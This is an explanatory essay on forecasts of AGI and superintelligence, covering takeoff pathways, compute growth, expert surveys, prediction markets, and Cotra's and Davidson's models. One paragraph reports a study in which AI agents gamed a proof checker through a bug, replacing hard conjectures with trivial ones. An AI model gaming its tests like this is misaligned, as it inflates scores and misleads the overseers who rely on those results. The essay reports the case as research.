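Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. AI could advance along several at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

| Pathway | Source of improvement | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, more data, larger models | Shortages of data, money, energy and chips; diminishing returns |
| New paradigms | Different designs or training methods | Unpredictable; good ideas become harder to find |
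| Collectives | Many AGIs working as an organisation or market | Computing costs; coordination; errors that spread |
| Recursive improvement | AI that helps to develop better AI | Slow experiments; unreliable tests; rising resource needs |

Scaling has the most evidence behind it. Performance on many tests has improved predictably with computing power, data and model size, and this is the only pathway for which forecasters can fit a model to past data. But developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade. AI-generated text could replace it, although repeatedly training a model on its own output in a naive way can make it worse. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, avoided this problem. It used search to find better moves than its neural network would have picked on its own, trained the network on the results, and repeated the cycle until it was superhuman at chess,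 shogi and Go. However, many real tasks lack the clear win or loss that these games provide.

If scaling stalls, progress may depend on new paradigms. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that even reaching AGI will require additions to current methods, such as the ability to keep learning after training. More radical changes, such as hardware that imitates neurons, are nearly impossible to forecast. The value of a new approach might also become clear only after someone has paid to try it at a large scale.

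Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, has proposed an "abstraction barrier" that might make a new paradigm necessary. On this hypothesis, AI that learns mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. For example, a model that knew only the science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI has proved new theorems, but Genewein and colleagues class this mostly as exploration within concepts that people supplied, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The Newton example is a thought experiment, and probably too little text survives from that period to train a modern model.

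Even if individual models stopped improving at the human level, companies could run more of them. In one illustration, a company that starts with enough computing power for 1,000 AGIs can run 10,000 a year later and 100 million after five years, or 1 million at 100 times the speed. Groups of AGIs would have advantages over human organisations. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management, and copies could directly share what they had learned.

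It is less clear that a crowd of median AIs could beat an organisation of experts, as the definition requires. Human organisations benefit from having people with different skills, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They still think it likely that a large enough group of AGIs would be superhuman, "at least in a quantitative sense". That seems most plausible for work that divides into many separate pieces, such as checking a million lines of code.

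AI could improve itself recursively by writing better code and designing better chips, producing better training data, or dividing work among specialised AIs and reinvesting the savings. The growth rate could then rise as AI improved, making growth faster than exponential. There is no precedent from which to estimate the speed, and experiments and chip manufacturing would still take time.

Self-improvement also requires a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Comparisons with people don't help above the human level, and AI can exploit errors in automated tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents protested and eventually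 staged a boycott, but they couldn't punish the cheats. If a self-improving AI fooled its tests like this, its scores would rise without any gain in ability.

Governments could slow all four pathways, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, although competition between countries would discourage this. Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will sufficiently solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that progress could be slower if it fails, since developers can't make good use of an AI they can't control.

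### Tenfold growth a year

To estimate the growth of effective compute, Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends:

- Better hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar.
- Investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold.
- Algorithms become three times as efficient.

The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 to be conservative. At that annual rate, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in four years and 10 billion-fold in ten.

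Small changes in the annual rate make a large difference over a decade. Without the rounding, effective compute grows about 32 billion-fold in ten years. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would make the ten-year total 1,024 times larger. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 3.4 million-fold in ten years.

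Investment is the trend least likely to last. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, annual spending would rise about 9,500-fold. Starting from $100 billion, it would reach more than $900 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues think that greater efficiency might sustain exponential growth if investment slowed. But if investment stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve nearly sevenfold every year to keep the full tenfold rate.

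The same distinction affects the report's answer to the worry that research gets harder as a field matures. The report cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. At tenfold annual growth, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. On a fixed budget, with 4.5-fold annual growth, it would take nearly two years. Either is much faster than training people, but the additional AI researchers would also need computing power for their experiments.

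These growth rates are not enough to date superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more effective compute it would need than AGI. The table shows how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take under three hypothetical requirements, if effective compute were all that mattered.

| Effective compute needed, relative to AGI | Years at 10-fold growth | Years at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
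| 1,000 times | 3 | 5 |
| 10 billion times | 10 | 15 |
| 100 billion billion times | 20 | 31 |

How much compute superintelligence requires matters more than how fast compute grows, and growth trends provide no evidence about that requirement. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or steady gains in capability might require exponentially more of it. Past scaling trends can't settle this, since they predict performance on existing tests and no test measures whether an AI outperforms a large organisation. If superintelligence needs a new paradigm, current methods may not reach it with any amount of computing power. A forecaster would also need a date for AGI to start from.

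Genewein and colleagues therefore give no median date or probability. They doubt that AI would stop exactly at the human level, because several of the obstacles would have to be insurmountable at once. With low confidence, they think it more likely that AI either levels off before AGI or passes fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They also write that the possibility of reaching superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", which is compatible with a probability as low as 5% by 2046.

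## Expert surveys and prediction platforms

Genewein and colleagues gave no date, but other researchers have asked AI experts for one. The method needs no theory of how AI will improve, since each expert reads a definition and answers with a year or a probability. But small differences in the wording or in the form of the answer can move the result by decades.

### Most professions, at the level of a typical human

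In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 replies. They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would associate the survey with one camp of researchers, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. An AI that could drive, sell and do office work might qualify under the second reading but not the first.

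Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. They treat this as a question about superintelligence. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
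|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply, and they expected HLMI soonest. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the overall median matches theirs, although every other group's median was 2048 or 2050. Their influence matters even more for the superintelligence question. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most-cited researchers put the probability of that at only 50%.

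The overall medians imply a probability of about two-thirds that takeoff lasts between 2 and 30 years. Takeoff here spans a wide range of ability, from that of a typical worker to far beyond that of the best one.

Müller and Bostrom also describe an earlier poll, in which Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference when AI would reach three levels of ability. The respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test (in which it has to pass for a human in conversation) by 2040, and doing Nobel Prize-level research by 2045. They expected AI to take longer to get from the school exam to the Turing test than from the Turing test to Nobel-level research.

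### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The survey kept the name HLMI but set a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom had. Unaided machines have to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whereas the earlier definition only required them to match a typical human in most professions. Experts' median date for HLMI was 2040 in the older survey and 2047 in the newer one. Because the definitions differ, the later date doesn't mean that experts became more cautious.

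Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average curve reaches 50%.

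| Survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible at the same time as HLMI or very soon afterwards. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it.

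Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave different dates for HLMI and full automation, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

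The list of occupations is probably the more important difference. Someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary office work, but after just trying to think of the last job machines could take over, they would have a very hard case in mind. The assumption about disruption could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought wars or other disasters were very likely to hold science back for decades.

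Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since "automation of labour" sounds like a prediction about who will have a job. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their review, writing that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly excluded adoption.

The date of 2116 also depends heavily on the curve-fitting. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Their answers would therefore have stopped at around 2073, and their probabilities for later years came from the fitted curves.

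Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait shrank by roughly 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from about 142 years to 93 for full automation. Respondents seem to have shortened all their timelines by about a third. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, most of them only a few years away, moved by an average of one year.

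### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of each question about dates. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each, while the other half were given the years and asked for the probabilities. Respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

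Both groups were asked about the same machine, so the 17-year gap between their answers is a pure framing effect, and it is larger than the 13-year shift since the previous survey. The shift still appears to be real. Grace and colleagues found a significant change when they compared only people who had supplied years in both surveys, and even the group with the later forecast gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 from 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than they are for the specific forecast of a 50% chance by 2047.

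The effect may be large partly because few respondents had a considered view. Only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the subject. But it also suggests that most respondents made up their forecasts on the spot, which would make them easily influenced by the wording.

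The answers about superintelligence also seem insensitive to definitions. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans across all professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75%, although their HLMI was only as good as a typical worker and therefore much further from superintelligence. If respondents had measured takeoff from the milestone in the question, Grace and colleagues' respondents should have given higher probabilities for the shorter step. The two samples differ, which could hide an effect, but many respondents seem to have judged whether takeoff in general would be fast or slow.

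Grace and colleagues also presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This is compatible with respondents' low probability of superintelligence within two years, because the feedback loop could take longer than that to get going.

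### An expert panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys the public and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its results. For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

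- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition raises the standard from a very good professional to the best one, but it doesn't cover every occupation. A reader could therefore easily mistake which milestone the panel's dates refer to.

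The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts give that an 80% chance, so with a conditional median of 2050, they give AGI only about a 40% chance by that year (half of 80%). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. The panel's conditional 2050 is not directly comparable with the unconditional 2047 from Grace and colleagues.

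Grace and colleagues' respondents expected HLMI earlier than LEAP's experts expect AGI, even though the LEAP experts answered two and a half years later and had seen much more progress. HLMI has to be better and cheaper than people at everything, while LEAP's AGI doesn't need to do any physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and can cost five times as much as a person. Because the easier milestone has the later date, the difference must come from the respondents or from the way the institute asked the question.

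One possible cause is that LEAP's question is about agreement. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. An earlier LEAP question had a more serious problem of this kind. Panelists had to estimate what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions, of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that such an answer is not a probability. Someone certain of slow progress might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% for a scenario they thought impossible. The critique also argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no good option for people who expected less. After the criticism, the institute corrected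 its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

The eighth wave repeated one question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Respondents used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average may have risen more than the experts' because they had more to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most.

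On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be on the level of agriculture or higher. An effect that large is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The 35% figure is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. Some of the difference arises because an average is more sensitive than a median to a few very high answers. An expert could also expect an enormous effect from AI that still fails at one occupation and so isn't AGI by the panel's definition.

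The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So the experts expect about two decades between an AI that reliably completes a day's programming and one that outperforms good professionals in every office job. Forecasters who treat full automation of coding as the start of a short takeoff expect a much shorter gap. The coding forecasts may already be too slow. Both groups expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

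### Tests with pass marks

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and update forecasts, which it combines into a single distribution for each question. Its questions about AGI list specific tests because someone eventually has to decide whether the predicted event has happened.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the lower bar. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

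The question about the first "general" AI system has harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copied from another forecasting site, requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

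*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) requires a superintelligence to be able to do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in the relevant field, either itself or through agents it designs. This includes physical work, but the AI only has to equal the best humans. Aguirre would call that full AGI, at least for cognitive tasks.

| Metaculus question | Median, October 2025 | Median, October 2026 | Range, October 2026 |
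|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 |

The date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier in one year, but the date for weakly general AI has hardly moved since November 2024, when it was also in October 2027. That is surprising given the rapid progress in this period. A likely reason is that the system has to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A company may have no interest in running a Turing test or teaching its best model an old video game, so the forecast partly depends on whether anyone will try. The start of the range for weakly general AI had already passed by late October 2026, so some forecasters either thought an existing system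 qualified or had not updated their forecasts.

The three medians are also hard to reconcile. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. But a system that can do everything the best humans can do would surely pass the tests for general AI. With the medians from a year earlier, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI.

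Part of the problem is that adding medians can give a date that is much too early when the interval has a long tail, as this one does. The forecasters also differ. About 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, but only 357 had forecast the interval to superintelligence, and those who chose to answer a question about superintelligence may expect faster progress than the rest. The median for casens's question has also fallen considerably since November 2024, when it was 42 months.

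Forecasts also depend on the kind of superintelligence. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a "superintelligent oracle" about 22 months after weak AGI, ten months sooner than superintelligent AI in general. An oracle is usually a system that only answers questions, so it would not need physical skills such as cooking a meal or playing football.

### How much the definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast can address: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. The questions about HLMI and the full automation of labour all concern capability, as do Metaculus's tests, except that someone has to run them. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale at a limited price, which partly concerns deployment. LEAP's question about AI's effect by 2040 concerns transformation.

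The stages can't explain the largest gap in these surveys, because HLMI and full automation both belong to the first stage. They also can't explain much of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's general AI and LEAP's AGI, because a company that had built LEAP's AGI would have a strong incentive to sell it. The tests may explain more, since a system could pass Metaculus's two-hour conversation test and exams without being able to do every office job, as LEAP requires. However, Metaculus also requires a capable robot and LEAP does not, which makes Metaculus's definition harder to meet in that respect.

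Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, who work at the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The surveys support this. LEAP's experts all answered the same question, and the middle half of their combined forecast still runs from 2039 to 2065. Some may have understood the wording differently, as Müller and Bostrom's puzzled correspondent shows can happen, but LEAP's definition is detailed enough that this probably isn't the main reason for the spread.

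They also find that forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power, and across different definitions of AGI. They consider this stronger evidence because they regard the methods as independent. The methods are probably less independent than they look, because AI researchers, Metaculus users and modellers follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. A single impressive product such as ChatGPT could shift all their forecasts at once.

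## Models that date AGI by computing power and automated tasks

The surveys asked experts when AI would match a given description. Some forecasters instead estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with the required abilities, then work out when a developer could afford that much.

These estimates usually start from a comparison with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and DeepMind's Shane Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with those of their contemporaries, although Moravec's two dates were 30 years apart.

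### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020, in a report for Open Philanthropy that people usually call Bio Anchors. It runs to more than 200 pages and was still a draft when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote a guide to it. Cotra forecast transformative AI, not AGI. She assumed that a neural network doing about as much computation per second as a human brain would probably be transformative, and estimated the cost of training one:

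- A brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra raised this to 10^16 for an AI, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.
- Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra used published trends to estimate how many.
- Each example lasts as long as the AI has to act before it learns how well it did. If that takes a second, training needs about 10^30 operations. If it takes a year, training needs about 30 million times as many.

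Nobody knew how long the examples would have to be, so Cotra spread her probability over short, medium and long ones. She also gave some weight to other "anchors", such as all the computation that animal brains have done during evolution, and kept 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and keep rising. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Karnofsky, writing on his blog Cold Takes, called this the best available method for making a best guess, but warned that it didn't have much of a track record.

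Most of Cotra's assumptions turned out well, but her forecast date now looks about twenty years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Over ten years, the difference between growing 1.3-fold and tripling each year compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

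Cotra relied on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra said she spent less time on this rate than on any other main parameter. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

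The biological comparisons, which drew most of the criticism, mattered much less. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the comparison to the human brain with examples lasting hours to days, because the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more damaging criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. If Cotra had used ranges, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates. She gave less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

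### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Cotra's model left out the help that AI could give to AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson added this in 2023 in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, another report for Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain. For a plumber, this includes working out why a pipe leaks but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that an organisation that made it a priority could adapt the AI and the workplace within a year, and that doing so would be profitable.

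The AI only has to match a professional, not the best one alive, but it has to do so at practically every task. Several specialised systems can meet the definition together.

Davidson measures progress towards AGI by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, whereas an AI that runs as a single copy could already be AGI. His takeoff starts at 20% and ends at 100%, and Bostrom's begins at about 100%. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because AI might reach it through a single success such as automated driving, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming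 the economy by then.

Like Cotra, Davidson assumes that enough computation would produce AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. His best guess is that AGI would take 10^36 operations and AI that can perform 20% of tasks would take 10^32, a gap of four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000). He considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

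The evidence for the size of this gap is weak, and different kinds of evidence point to different sizes:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that it might take two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
- Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extending this trend to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 points, which seems more than enough to cross the gap. A network ten times larger might need 100 times the training, so this suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude.
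- If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

The brain comparison is especially doubtful because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. An AI could automate a fifth of the economy's tasks while lacking abilities that even the least capable workers have, which would make the gap between that point and full automation wider than human IQ suggests. But firms often have to reorganise a whole job before they can automate any of it, so AI might become useful for partial automation only shortly before it could do everything.

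### Growth with diminishing returns

The speed at which AI crosses the gap depends on three quantities:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Investment raises spending directly, and research improves software and hardware. For both kinds of research, Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which progress comes from research effort but becomes harder as technology improves:

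Growth rate of the technology = r × growth rate of cumulative research

Here r is the number of times the technology doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Davidson estimates from historical data that r is about 5 for the amount of computation a dollar buys and about 1.25 for software, though he calls some of the software data shaky.

Suppose researchers have put 100,000 years of work into AI software. If r is 1.25, doubling the software's efficiency takes about 74,000 more years of work, bringing the total to about 174,000. The next doubling takes another 129,000. Each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work as the one before, so a research staff of constant size would make slower and slower progress.

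AI can offset this because better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, the next doubling requires 1.74 times as much work but has twice as many workers, so it takes only 87% as long as the last one and progress accelerates. If r were 0.8, each doubling would require 2.4 times as much work as the last and take 19% longer, so progress would slow down. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson's estimate for software is only slightly above 1, and he gives about a 65% chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which software improves at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware.

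Before AGI, AI does only some research tasks. If it automates half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. As long as AI keeps up on its half, total output at least doubles. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x).

The gain can be larger because AI can do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that people still do limit how useful this extra work is. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64. These figures are for the immediate boost, before diminishing returns set in.

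Some inputs remain scarce even after AI can do every cognitive task. Chip research needs laboratories and machines, and software research needs computing power for experiments. Davidson's full model includes both constraints, but he says his estimate of how much the physical bottlenecks would limit chip research and the economy is a "wild guess".

### How the width of the gap sets the speed

Suppose that without help from AI, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. This is roughly the average rate in a simple version of Davidson's model. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would then take eight years.

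Suppose each order of magnitude automates another 20% of tasks and progress speeds up by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI when people still do half the tasks, and ten times as fast when they do a tenth.

| Tasks AI can automate | Average share left to people | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
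| 40% to 60% | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | | 8 | 3.2 |

AI's help makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, and automating the last fifth of the tasks takes about ten weeks. Davidson found about the same overall speed-up in simulations of his full model, although the simulations also include diminishing returns and stronger effects from automation.

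Repeating the calculation for other gaps shows how much the width of the gap matters. The last column assumes growth of one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10.7-fold.

| Gap in effective compute | Takeoff at 3.2-fold initial growth | Takeoff at 10-fold initial growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 100 times | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
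| 10,000 times | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 million times | 6.4 years | 3.2 years |

A wider gap makes takeoff slower, but it can also bring AGI closer. Suppose AGI needs eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's AI, and AI gives no help until it can automate 20% of tasks. If the gap between that point and AGI is two orders of magnitude, developers must first cover six orders on their own at the slower growth rate. That takes 12 years and takeoff adds 1.6, so AGI arrives in 13.6 years. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20% after 4 years and takeoff lasts 4.8. AGI then arrives in 8.8 years because AI starts helping earlier.

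This trade-off holds only if the requirement for AGI stays the same. If AGI is easier to build than expected, it can arrive sooner and takeoff can also be faster, because the gap can't be wider than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Developers can cross a narrow gap quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run.

### Davidson's results and the step to superintelligence

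The full model gives a takeoff of about five years when every parameter is set to its best guess. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs, discarding parameter values that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Many runs also made research on AI software and chips easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Both changes shorten takeoff, and the simulation's median takeoff is about three years.

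| Percentile | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100%, whole economy | Years from 20% to 100%, AI software and chip research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The takeoff columns include only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. Takeoff looks slower for research because the measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already be doing most AI research.

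Davidson's own forecast covers a wider range than the model's results. The model leaves out training data and delays in putting AI to use, both of which could slow takeoff, and it assumes that AI improves smoothly, although a sudden jump could make takeoff much faster. His median is still three years, but his 90th percentile rises to 20 years and his 10th falls to about four months. These forecasts are about what AI could do, and he expects its actual effect on the economy to lag behind, though very capable AI might remove some of the obstacles to its own use.

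Davidson's Open Philanthropy report also estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence, which he defines as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks. He thinks this step would probably take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. In the simulation, software improves extremely fast as AI approaches full automation, which supports part of his argument. But the Monte Carlo results include no distribution for the step to superintelligence, and Davidson says this step was not his main focus.

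Davidson supports the estimate with a rough calculation, which Alexander reproduces in explaining the model on Astral Codex Ten. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. Davidson assumes that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. If training the first AGI takes 10^32 operations over four months, a tenth of that computing power could then run about 100 million copies. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

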